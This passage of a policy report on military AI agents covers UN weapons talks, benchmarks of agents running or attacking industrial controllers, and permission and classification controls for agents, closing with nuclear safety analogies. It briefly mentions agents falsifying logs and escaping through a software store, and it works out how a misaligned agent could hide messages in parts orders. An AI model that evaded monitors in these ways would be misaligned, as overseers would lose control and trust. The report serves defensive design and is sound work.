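A sliding scale makes sense for defence, where delay can mean losing a network. But someone must decide when the scale moves. If an agent's own alerts could move it, an enemy could gain by setting off false alarms. The scale would also need to apply only inside the Army's network. When Pugh spoke of agents taking a "response action", he apparently meant stopping a breach, but in US doctrine the term can also mean action on somebody else's network, which needs separate authority however severe the attack.

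### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. On 4 September 2026 its expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument, including a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control, and measures on accountability. According to an automatic transcript of a later meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute. The United States and France said the group still had to settle when a modified system needs a new legal review.

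In November, seven countries, without a major military power leading them, proposed negotiations on binding rules. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, lists the United States and Israel as opponents too, and says around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon.

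Russia had argued in September that existing law applies and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States had asked for several more years of expert work and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere by majority vote, as other governments did for nuclear weapons in 2017, but the states with the most advanced weapons would probably not join it.

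Even a binding agreement might not cover cyber agents. The expert group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". An agent that directs missiles could be one of those components, but one that deletes files on a server would fall outside the description unless governments agreed to treat the software itself as a weapon.

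## Agents acting on industrial control systems and critical infrastructure

Industrial control systems operate pumps, valves and circuit breakers, so a wrong command can spill fuel or black out a town. An AI agent could send such a command while helping to run a plant, while attacking an enemy's plant, or after reaching a plant's network by accident on its way to another target.

### From sensor to valve

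Suppose a military base stores diesel for its generators in a tank. A sensor measures the fuel level and reports it to a controller, a small, sturdy computer that repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and sends commands to valves and pumps. The controller keeps the inlet valve open until the fuel reaches a level that staff have chosen, then closes it. At an electrical substation, a similar device measures current and opens a circuit breaker if the current is too high.

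Operators use a screen to monitor levels, temperatures and alarms, and to change settings or start a spare pump. They usually can't see the fuel itself, so a false reading can mislead them as easily as it misleads the controller.

Dangerous industrial plants also have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and logic, which shuts equipment down when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. It does this regardless of production targets, and a mistake in the ordinary controller shouldn't disable it.

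Engineers call these systems operational technology. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, divides a site into levels, with sensors and valves at level 0, controllers at 1, operators' screens at 2, site-wide supervision at 3 and office networks at 4 and 5. Language models typically work at the office levels, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The lower levels mostly use simpler predictive models, such as those that estimate when a machine will need maintenance.

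### Why availability and timing come before secrecy

An office can usually disconnect a computer it suspects has been hacked, but a base that disconnects the controller of its water pumps may lose its water. Operators are reluctant to restart such controllers even for security updates.

A correct command is also useless if it comes too late. A breaker has to open within a fraction of a second of a short circuit, while the controller of a large water tank may have an hour to act. CISA warns that AI may not meet these time limits, which vary by sector and matter most when the AI takes part in control. A language model that needs a minute to answer could plan a night's pumping but would be too slow to trip a breaker.

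Secrecy still has some value, although knowing the level in a fuel tank doesn't let an enemy overfill it. Network and logic diagrams help an attacker, and readings can reveal what an organisation is doing. A sudden rise in a base's fuel use might show that a unit is about to leave.

### An agent that helps run a plant

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) gave small language models part of an operator's job at a simulated acetone plant. Conventional controllers ran the process, and 11 separate safety functions protected it. The agents could start a spare pump or change a setting but couldn't switch off a safety function. Each of the 20 scenarios included one or more faults, such as a failed pump or a leak.

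Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. In the series of tests that covered all four models, three of them cut this to between five and eight, and to seven even when nothing checked whether their commands were sensible. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, did worse:

| Check on Llama's commands | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| The same model acting as judge | 15 |
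| Fixed rules | 7 |
| Fixed rules and a 30-minute simulation | 9 |

The rules required the agent to cite real measurements, follow procedures and stay within its authority. They may have helped partly because filling in the required record steered the model towards a usable command. They did not help another model, Qwen3 8B, which had eight stops with the rules and seven without any check. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops could be chance.

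An agent can also make a fault worse. In one scenario, an agent with no check on its commands lowered the target level of a leaking drum, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without an agent. In four other scenarios, cooling had failed and none of the single actions tested could keep the plant within its limits. The best available response was to escalate the problem, which an agent that prioritizes finishing its task might not do.

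The simulation paused the plant's clock while a model was working. Average decision times ranged from 8 seconds to nearly 7 minutes. After the most urgent pump failure, the plant stopped in about 7 minutes if nobody intervened. In a separate test, the monitoring software took about two minutes to confirm a similar failure. On a real plant, the slowest combinations of model and check would often have responded too late.

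### Agents that attack a plant

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) connected four commercial controllers to simulated tanks and heating processes. They gave agents network access to a controller and a harmful goal, such as keeping a tank too full for 30 seconds. Agents using five models reached the goal in 75 of 240 runs, or 31 percent. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, and the next best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in 15.

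In 98 runs, the agent never got a valid reading from the controller. In another 62, it changed a setting that affected the process but couldn't keep the process in the harmful state long enough. The other five unsuccessful runs ended between those two stages.

Unfamiliar equipment gave only weak protection. In 60 further runs with a simpler connection, every agent got far enough to change a relevant setting. Zhou and colleagues therefore regard the difficulty of communicating with a controller as something that slows attackers but doesn't provide security. They also found that, among runs in which an agent changed a relevant setting, more detailed readings raised the share that reached the goal from 44 to 64 percent. Operators need those readings, but a plant can provide them without letting everyone who sees them change settings.

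The controllers' own protection also had gaps. In the single-tank test, the harmful range began at 85 percent full, but the controller didn't force the level down until it reached 90 percent. Agents that changed a relevant setting reached their goal in 25 of 34 runs. A safety limit has to cover the whole harmful range, including dangerous combinations of level and temperature.

The agents started with access to the controller, no operators intervened, and the tests didn't measure damage to equipment, so the 31 percent is not the chance of an agent damaging a real plant.

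AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it after getting stuck in the ordinary computer network, so AISI cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment. AISI reported that by May a newer version had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7 to 65 percent.

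GPT-5.5 did not complete Cooling Tower, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, although it was easily the best model in PLCBench. One plausible reason is that PLCBench gave it the controller's address, while Cooling Tower required it to get through other systems first. If so, barriers between a plant's office network and its controllers could stop an agent that could do harm if it reached them. But Cooling Tower has no active defenders, so it doesn't measure how well a defended plant would resist an attack.

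### Stuxnet and Triton

Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant until some of them broke, while operators saw normal readings. The worm needed no explosive, because a fast-spinning machine can destroy itself if its controller sends the wrong commands. Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz, but it checked for particular equipment, which largely confined the physical damage to the target. The damage would be much less reliably confined if an agent spread as widely but used its own judgement to recognise the target.

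The Triton malware, discovered in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, reached the plant's separate safety system. A safety system that an intruder can reach over the network is less independent than its designers intended. The attackers apparently made a mistake, and the safety controllers shut the plant down, which led investigators to the malware. If the attack had worked as intended, the plant might have kept running without protection against a later fault or a deliberately dangerous command.

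Attacks of this sort used to require extensive preparation for one particular plant. Zhou and colleagues argue that capable agents can now learn some of what they need while interacting with a controller. Their results support this for simple simulated processes, which are far easier to understand than an enrichment plant. Zhou and colleagues also cite a more recent real case of destructive activity against industrial devices and office systems, reported by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, but they don't link it to AI.

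### An agent that reaches a plant by accident

An agent can disrupt a plant without having a harmful goal. Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing* describes a small Stanford student project in which four models looked for security flaws in a simulated water-treatment plant. They had permission to test it within written limits. Every 20 seconds, a program checked whether the plant was working properly and its chemical levels were safe.

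Claude Haiku found eight of the ten flaws, but the plant passed only 17 percent of the checks during that run. The other three models found one or two flaws each, and the plant passed every check. Each model ran only once, which is too few runs to rank them or reliably estimate how often they would disrupt a plant. Still, a military agent that was only looking for a route through a water utility could cause similar disruption, and the utility's staff wouldn't know that a test or an attack was under way.

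A plant's owner can limit an agent that works there. An attacking force can restrict its own agent, and has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is lawful. If someone else's agent enters a utility's systems by accident, the utility can't set that agent's permissions, so it has to rely on its network barriers, staff and safety equipment.

### The December 2025 guidance

The guidance from December 2025 is for owners who install AI in their own plants. CISA wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre, the US National Security Agency, the FBI, and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies want owners to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether they need it, test and govern it, keep it under human oversight, and make sure it can fail safely.

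The agencies advise most firmly that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because their output can be unreliable and contain made-up facts. They also advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person in the loop, since a problem can get worse before operators notice it.

The agencies prefer a design in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent route back in. An agent connected this way has read access at most, so it can't open a valve by mistake. If the agent is meant to control valves, it needs a route in, and the plant has to rely on safe limits, human checks and the ability to return to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control works only if the staff still know how to do it, and the agencies warn that reliance on AI can erode those skills.

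Two other recommendations would help investigators and operators after a mistake. Logs should record the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. Supplier contracts should let operators turn off AI features built into equipment.

The guidance is voluntary and leaves owners to work out how much time their operators would have to correct a mistake. Its main example, an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, is an easy case because an error may lead the owner to replace a part too early. An operator may have only minutes to respond when an agent opens a valve by mistake.

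### A wrong command to a fuel tank

Suppose the base's diesel tank can hold 50,000 litres and now contains 35,000. The inlet supplies 1,200 litres a minute, and the generators burn 200. If the inlet stays open, the tank overflows after:

(capacity − present volume) / (inflow − outflow) = 15,000 / 1,000 = 15 minutes

Staff ask an agent to fill a fuel tank to 40,000 litres. The agent confuses it with a larger tank and sets the controller to stop filling at 60,000 litres. The tank can't hold that much, so the controller won't close the valve.

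**A software permission** could reject any stop level above 42,000 litres, which would block this command at once, whoever was on duty. But it checks only the requested stop level, not how much fuel is in the tank. If the level sensor were stuck at 35,000 litres, the agent could send the correct stop level, the software would accept it, and the tank would still overflow.

If nobody answers an approval request, no fuel enters the tank, and the generators can run for another 175 minutes. If the operator overlooks the wrong number and approves the request, the tank will overflow after 15 minutes unless someone closes the valve. An alarm at 45,000 litres would sound after ten minutes, leaving five. If the operator needs four minutes to notice the alarm and work out what is wrong, and the valve takes 30 seconds to close, filling stops 30 seconds before the tank would overflow. If the inlet supplied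 fuel twice as fast, the alarm would leave only about two and a quarter minutes, and about 4,900 litres would spill before the valve closed.

A mechanical float valve closes the inlet when the fuel lifts a float to the 47,500-litre mark. It needs no software or electricity, and an agent can't change it over a network. It would close after 12.5 minutes, or less than six at the faster rate. The valve can stick, so staff have to test it regularly.

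| What goes wrong | Software permission | Approval step | Float valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends a stop level of 60,000 litres | Blocks the command | Works if the operator spots the number | Prevents the spill |
| Level sensor sticks at 35,000 litres | No help | No wrong number to spot | Prevents the spill |
| Agent never opens the inlet | Helps only if a rule sets a minimum level | No command to review | No help, and the generators run dry |

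A base could use checking software, a human operator and a float valve together to keep wrong commands from overfilling a tank. Suppose the software misses 5 percent of wrong commands, the operator misses 20 percent of those that remain, and the float valve sticks 1 percent of the time. If these failures are independent, one wrong command in 10,000 causes a spill. But if the software and the operator's screen take the tank's size from the same incorrect record, the software and the operator may both accept every wrong command that matches it. One such command in 100 would then cause a spill, because only the float valve would be left to prevent it.

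## Limiting an agent's permissions across classified networks

Permissions limit what an agent can do, whether it is confused, deceived or ignoring its orders. But they don't make it behave well within those limits, and tight limits make it less useful.

### Least privilege and the controls around it

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access it needs for its current task. An agent ordering a fuel pump for truck 14, for example, doesn't need other trucks' records or the right to change the delivery address. Without that access, the worst it can do is probably order the wrong part.

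Limiting permissions is harder for an agent than for ordinary software, because nobody knows beforehand which steps the agent will choose. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), lists this as an open question. One compromise is to give the agent very few permissions at first, add one when a sub-task needs it, and remove it afterwards. The agent will sometimes stall while it waits for a permission, which tempts staff to grant broad access at the start.

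Least privilege depends on several other controls, including reliable identification of each agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends giving each agent its own identity, backed by a cryptographic key and listed in a register. Other systems should refuse any agent that isn't in the register. If an agent uses an officer's login, the logs can't show which of them acted, and staff can't cut off the agent without cutting off the officer.

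The agencies also want credentials to expire when the job ends. Multiplying the number of systems a credential opens by the hours it stays valid gives a rough way to compare credentials. One that opens 12 systems for a year gives a thief 105,120 system-hours, while one that opens two systems for 30 minutes gives one system-hour. Expiry helps less against the agent itself, which can keep renewing its credentials while the job lasts. It also doesn't help if an attacker can forge new ones. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to create access tokens for government email and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

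A gateway is software between the agent and its tools that checks every tool call against a policy. Each check has to cover which agent is calling, on whose behalf, and where the data would go. Permissions need to be rechecked while the agent runs, because an attacker can exploit one that should have lapsed. *Parallax* (2026) proposes fixed rules for most of these decisions, with a language model judging only the cases that need more context. The gateway also has to be the agent's only route out of its environment. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a software store that they needed for their work.

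Finally, the gateway should record each call in a log that the agent can't alter. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), from the US National Security Agency, recommends recording the exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint that will no longer match if someone edits the result later. Unlike the logs that some agents falsified in the Hugging Face incident, a gateway's log would show the request that reached the tool, though only after the call was made.

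### The confused deputy problem

A confused deputy is a program with broad rights that uses them on behalf of someone who lacks those rights. In the agencies' hypothetical example, a company lets an agent install software updates on all its devices. An insider without administrator rights asks the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. No password is stolen and every system checks the agent's account correctly, but the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

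The remedy is to check the requester's rights and the limits of the task as well as the agent's rights:

permitted actions = agent's rights ∩ requester's rights ∩ task's rights

The symbol ∩ means that an action has to be in all three sets: what the agent may do, what its user may do, and what the task requires. Suppose a supply agent can spend $50,000, the sergeant using it can spend $5,000, and the task is to buy a $400 pump. If the gateway checks only the agent's rights, the sergeant can spend ten times her limit. Checking her rights too prevents this, but text planted in the parts catalogue could still cause the agent to misspend her $5,000, because it is working on her behalf, unless the task limit caps the loss at $400.

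Someone has to write that limit for every task, and the software has to pass along the sergeant's identity whenever one agent hands work to another. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST considers a combination of controls necessary here, including least privilege and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

### The Bell–LaPadula rules and the high-water mark

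Least privilege limits which systems an agent can use. It doesn't by itself stop an agent that legitimately reads a secret from repeating it somewhere else. The Bell–LaPadula model, which two researchers developed for the US Air Force in the 1970s, deals with that problem. As *History-sensitive versus future-sensitive approaches to security in distributed systems* (2010) explains, it gives each user or program a clearance, which is the highest level it may reach, and a current level. Each document has a classification. Two rules follow:

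- **No reading up:** the document's classification must be no higher than the reader's clearance.
- **No writing down:** the destination's classification must be no lower than the writer's current level.

The high-water mark determines how the current level changes. After each document, the new level is the higher of the old level and the document's classification:

new level = max(old level, classification of the document)

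An agent that reads 99 unclassified pages and one Secret page is treated as Secret, and so is everything it writes afterwards. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that work across many requests, applies the same principle by combining the labels of everything the model has been shown.

The principle also covers information restricted to named people. In an example from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, so only B and C may read a text that draws on both.

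These rules protect secrecy but not accuracy. Copying an enemy's phone messages onto a Secret network breaks neither rule, even if the messages contain planted instructions. *SPA* therefore adds the Biba model, which stops untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy inputs.

### A Secret report and an unclassified order

Suppose a Secret report shows that a battalion in a hot country will move to a mountain region in January. A logistics agent cleared for Secret reads the report and works out that the battalion needs 400 sets of snow chains. The agent has to order them from a civilian supplier through an unclassified system.

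| What the agent tries to do | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open a Top Secret annex | Blocked | No reading up |
| Open the Secret report | Allowed | The agent's level rises to Secret |
| Save a list of equipment in a Secret folder | Allowed | The folder is at the agent's level |
| Send the order for snow chains | Blocked | No writing down |
| Send an unrelated order for printer paper | Blocked | The agent is still at Secret |
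| Load its notes in a new unclassified session | Blocked | The notes have a Secret label |

A new unclassified session with no notes could place the order, but the agent would no longer know that the battalion needed snow chains. Applied strictly, the rules prevent the leak but also stop the agent from doing the job. Someone with authority has to decide that the order itself is unclassified, and a person or system has to transfer it to the unclassified network.

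### What a cross-domain solution checks

A cross-domain solution is an approved device or system that checks data and passes it between classification domains. For the snow chains, it could accept only a fixed form and check that:

- the sender may release this type of message, and the label permits release
- the part number is in the catalogue, and the quantity is within a set range
- the depot is on an approved list
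- the file contains no free text, edit history or hidden data.

Checks like these work well on forms but much less well on prose, because a paragraph can imply the battalion's destination without using any forbidden term. A force that wants its agents to send messages to less classified networks automatically should give them forms to fill in, although no form can cover every request.

### Leaks through memory, summaries and the order itself

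An agent's memory can carry classified information to a lower network if the software doesn't label saved notes by classification. Suppose an agent reads a Secret report and saves a note that the battalion needs winter equipment. If an unclassified session loads that note a week later, the report's main point has reached the lower network, even though no one copied the report itself. The NSA warns that long-lived or overlapping context can leak between tasks in this way.

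Summaries cause a similar problem. If the agent shortens the report to "one unit moves north this winter", the sentence may still be Secret even though it has no names or dates. To label it correctly, software would need to track which parts of the report influenced it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this kind of tracking inside a language model an open challenge. Labeling the whole summary Secret is safe, but it also restricts access to the harmless parts.

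The order can also reveal the plan even when every field is correct. A supplier who sees 400 sets of snow chains going to a battalion in a hot country can guess that the battalion will move somewhere snowy. No filter can remove that clue, because it comes from the order itself. Staff could draw the chains from a central stock that they refill every year, but this costs money and requires planning well ahead.

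A deceived or misaligned agent could also hide information in the parts orders it places. With 1,000 parts, quantities from 1 to 500, 12 depots and 30 delivery dates, there are 180 million valid orders. Each order can therefore carry up to log₂(180,000,000), or about 27 bits, which is enough to identify a 100-metre square in an area 1,000 kilometres across. This leak is much less likely than the supplier's guess, because the recipient would have to know the code. Letting the agent choose only among eight standard kits, with staff setting everything else, would cut the limit to 3 bits per order.

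Another model could check messages before release. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), this checker is given only the protected records and the proposed output, and it approves the output only if it is unrelated in meaning to every record. This could catch a careless summary. But an order for snow chains is related to a report about a winter deployment, so a strict checker would block the order, and a checker lenient enough to allow it might miss a real leak.

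### Four ways to arrange agents across domains

| Design | Speed | Usefulness | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent per domain | Fast within a domain, slow between domains | No agent can use information from a higher domain | People who carry information down by hand |
| One-way transfer upwards | Fast upwards, nothing comes down | The Secret agent sees stock levels but can't order | Planted text that arrives from below |
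| Human-released messages | Minutes to hours per message | The Secret agent can get orders placed | Reviewers who approve too readily |
| One agent spanning domains | Seconds | Greatest, as long as its level stays low | One fault could expose every level |

Separate agents are the simplest arrangement to secure, but they require the force to run a model in every domain, and the Pentagon already has too few secure computers. One-way transfers often use a data diode, a link that physically can't carry signals back. The lower network therefore never receives an acknowledgement, so staff need another way to find out whether a transfer failed.

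Human release works well for the snow chains, but reviewing 600 orders a day at five minutes each would keep more than six people busy full-time. NIST's August post on agents, quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*, lists "overusing Human-in-the-Loop approvals" among poor practices. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* describes an alternative from the same post, in which a person approves a "flight plan" in advance and software stops the agent if it departs from the plan. A logistics officer might approve a month's orders this way and review only the exceptions.

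A spanning agent is the most tempting design because it needs no handover, but it soon loses much of this advantage under the high-water mark, which raises the agent's label to the highest classification it has read. If each document it reads has a 2 percent chance of being Secret and is otherwise unclassified, the chance that it can still send an unclassified message is 36 percent after 50 documents and below 2 percent after 200. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that an agent's label "can quickly become too restrictive". Staff would then be under pressure to override the label.

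Leaks between levels of access have already happened in civilian systems. The NSA describes a connection between agents and GitHub, a code-storage site, that gave tools access to all of a user's repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones, which is "writing down" in Bell–LaPadula terms.

For now, the best arrangement for most military work seems to be a separate agent on each network, with information moving up automatically and a person approving anything that moves down. The delay from human review matters little for something like snow chains, but it matters more for a warning that must reach a unit without a Secret network within seconds. A force could prepare fixed warning messages for such cases. A single agent spanning several networks would be easier to justify if software could reliably track which sources influenced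 each sentence.

### Guidance and practice in 2026

On 1 May 2026, the day the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies for classified networks, CISA (2026) released the allied guidance on agents, which advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, co-wrote the guidance. The agreements and the guidance don't strictly conflict, because a model on a Secret network may do no more than answer questions. But it would be hard to describe an agent's work with Secret intelligence as non-sensitive.

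Approval at Impact Level 6 does not determine which Secret files an agent may open or where it may send them. Edwards reports that Oracle's government cloud supports levels 2 to 6, as well as Top Secret and special access programmes. Using one supplier at every level makes it easier to run the same model in each domain, but the separation between domains still depends on the networks, accounts and gateways.

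The technology for enforcing permissions is also immature. The NSA paper concerns MCP, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and a tool that a user has approved can later change what it does without a new approval. The NSA recommends grouping tools by the classification of the data they handle and filtering outgoing traffic. It adds that security gateways designed for MCP are still at an early stage and should be used cautiously with sensitive data.

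NIST is still setting out principles. More than 600 people and organisations commented on its February draft, and in October it published ten tenets, under which an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. The uses proposed in the draft are office work, security analysis and software development, so the project may not answer questions specific to classified networks. However, NIST does ask in the draft how to set the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, which is a central problem for intelligence work.

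Applying even the basic recommendations would be a large job. Each of the hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil would need its own identity, an owner and an expiry date.

### The Pentagon's classification pilot

All the rules about reading and writing assume that documents are labelled correctly. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Feinberg ordered a pilot in which AI will help assign these labels, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). The pilot will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools from the Air Force, and is due to start on a small scale within six months. If it succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the Pentagon's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now.

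The present classification system has serious faults. In an August notice, the Air Force complained of outdated guidance, high error rates and frequent over-classification, and put the backlog of paper documents at about 140 million pages. Over-classification also makes agents less useful, because one document wrongly marked Secret raises the classification level of everything an agent writes after reading it.

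Setting a level too low is more dangerous. If ACME mislabelled 1 percent of the backlog, and half of those errors set the level too low, 700,000 pages would be open to people and agents who shouldn't see them. The 1 percent rate is hypothetical, and human classifiers might do worse. But an error in a single authoritative reference could spread to every gateway that relies on it, while hundreds of officials working separately are less likely to make the same mistake.

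Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling and that most information isn't sensitive enough for an error to matter much. He also warned that AI could make mistakes faster, that allies with weaker security might receive misclassified files, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from documents released separately. The snow chains are a small example of this last risk, because an order for them, the battalion's location and its training schedule might each be harmless alone.

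The Pentagon didn't immediately tell Lawrence which models the pilot will use. It could test them on documents that experienced officials have labelled independently, including sets that are Secret only in combination. It should also bar any agent that sends messages from changing labels, because an agent that can relabel a Secret report as unclassified can get past every rule that depends on the label.

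## Nuclear weapon safety controls as a model for agent permissions

Since the 1940s, the United States has limited who and what can set off its nuclear weapons. Some of its methods would suit AI agents, especially methods that withhold something the agent needs in order to act. Others work only because a bomb, unlike an AI agent, can't try to bypass its controls.

### Always and never

A US nuclear weapon must detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and at no other time or place. Insiders call this the always/never rule, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook on nuclear weapons.

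The two halves of the rule conflict because most safeguards are also parts that can fail. Suppose a weapon has three safety switches in a row, and each closes 99.9 percent of the time when the crew arms the weapon. All three will close about 99.7 percent of the time, so the switches alone would make about three weapons in 1,000 useless in a war. In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, wanted to add a safety switch to missile warheads. Weaver reports in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the Army objected because the switch would make the warheads less reliable.

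An approval step for an agent has the same drawback, since it can delay a correct order as well as a wrong one. Better rules can't remove this drawback entirely. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a theorem implying that a rule-based check that never approves an unsafe program will sometimes reject a safe one.

Until the late 1950s, the United States kept the nuclear core outside the weapon and inserted it shortly before use. A crash before the core was inserted could set off the conventional explosive but couldn't cause a nuclear explosion. Safety came to depend on switches once engineers began sealing the core inside the weapon, which they did partly because nobody can insert one into a missile warhead in flight.

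Leaving the firing command out of an agent's tools is the equivalent of keeping a nuclear weapon's core separate, and is the strictest form of least privilege. To decide what else to leave out, *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) proposes listing the wrong actions an AI system could take in a mission, then withdrawing any permission that those actions need and the correct action doesn't. In its hypothetical example, withdrawing two permissions stops a system from marking lines top secret without checking them and from leaking classified information, but still lets it do its job. The method doesn't work when the right and wrong actions need the same permission, as they do if the agent's job is to fire.

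### The Goldsboro accident

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Each bomb was about 260 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

In each bomb, a pin kept the generator from supplying power. The pin had to be pulled sideways, which was unlikely to happen by accident, but the crew could pull it from the cockpit with a lanyard. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled the pin from one of the bombs. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a once-classified review from 1987 that describes the steps that followed as a natural consequence of the fall. Pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran, the batteries came on, and when the bomb hit the ground, a switch inside it sent the firing signal.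 Only the ready-safe switch, which the crew controlled and had left on "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion.

Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later counted four safety mechanisms on this bomb, three of which the break-up and fall had damaged or activated. The four mechanisms gave less protection than four independent ones would have, because a fall from a disintegrating bomber resembles a fall in a deliberate attack. The fourth, the ready-safe switch, held because it depended on a decision by the crew.

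That switch wasn't very dependable either. A 28-volt signal from the aircraft operated it, so a short circuit could too. Wellerstein describes a Sandia film that mentions some 30 incidents in which such switches had operated by accident. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many switches were in service and for how long, but the incidents suggest it was lucky that the bomb at Goldsboro didn't detonate.

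The other bomb's parachute didn't open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its ready-safe switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts that the bomb needed to detonate, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). The 1987 review states that the bomb's conventional explosive went off, but Weaver reports no explosion.

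### The Walske criteria

In 1966 and 1968, bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain and Greenland and spread radioactive material. Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set numerical limits in March 1968, and the United States still uses essentially the same ones:

- In normal storage and operation, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation may be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
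- In a crash, fire or other abnormal event, it may be no more than one in a million per event.
- If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT may be no more than one in a million.

The first two limits apply before the weapon receives the signals that prepare it to fire. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, counts 32 US nuclear weapon accidents. If each accident had involved one weapon that only just met the one-in-a-million limit, the chance of a nuclear detonation in at least one of the 32 would have been about 0.003 percent.

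By the rule of three, it would take an enormous number of failure-free runs to show through testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that an agent meets such limits.

| Failure rate to establish | Runs needed without a failure | Time at 5,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 14 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 600 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | about 1,600 years |

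A developer could save time by testing many copies at once, but a single failure would raise the number of runs needed to show a failure rate of at most one in a million to about 4.7 million. A new version of the model would need a new series of tests, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra within about three months.

Weapons engineers also couldn't confirm a failure rate of one in a million by testing, because they would have needed far more parts than anyone would ever build. Instead, they combined separate barriers. If two barriers each fail in one accident in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in one accident in a million. Testers can establish each barrier's rate with about 3,000 trials. But a flaw that the barriers share would undo much of the benefit, and Weaver warns that independence is harder to achieve in more complex systems.

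The engineers also had to learn how their parts failed. After the 1968 letter, a new safety group at Sandia burned circuit boards, wires and switches, and found that many behaved unpredictably. It displayed the remains in a "burned board room" to persuade managers and visiting Pentagon officials. Within two years the laboratory had a new design approach, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, but by 1990 only half of stockpiled weapons used it. An armed force that connects agents to weapons before adding barriers could face a similar delay.

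Nobody can predict a language model's behaviour as well as engineers can predict when a metal will melt. Sandia's method therefore suits the conventional hardware and software around a model better than the model itself.

### Six nuclear controls and their equivalents

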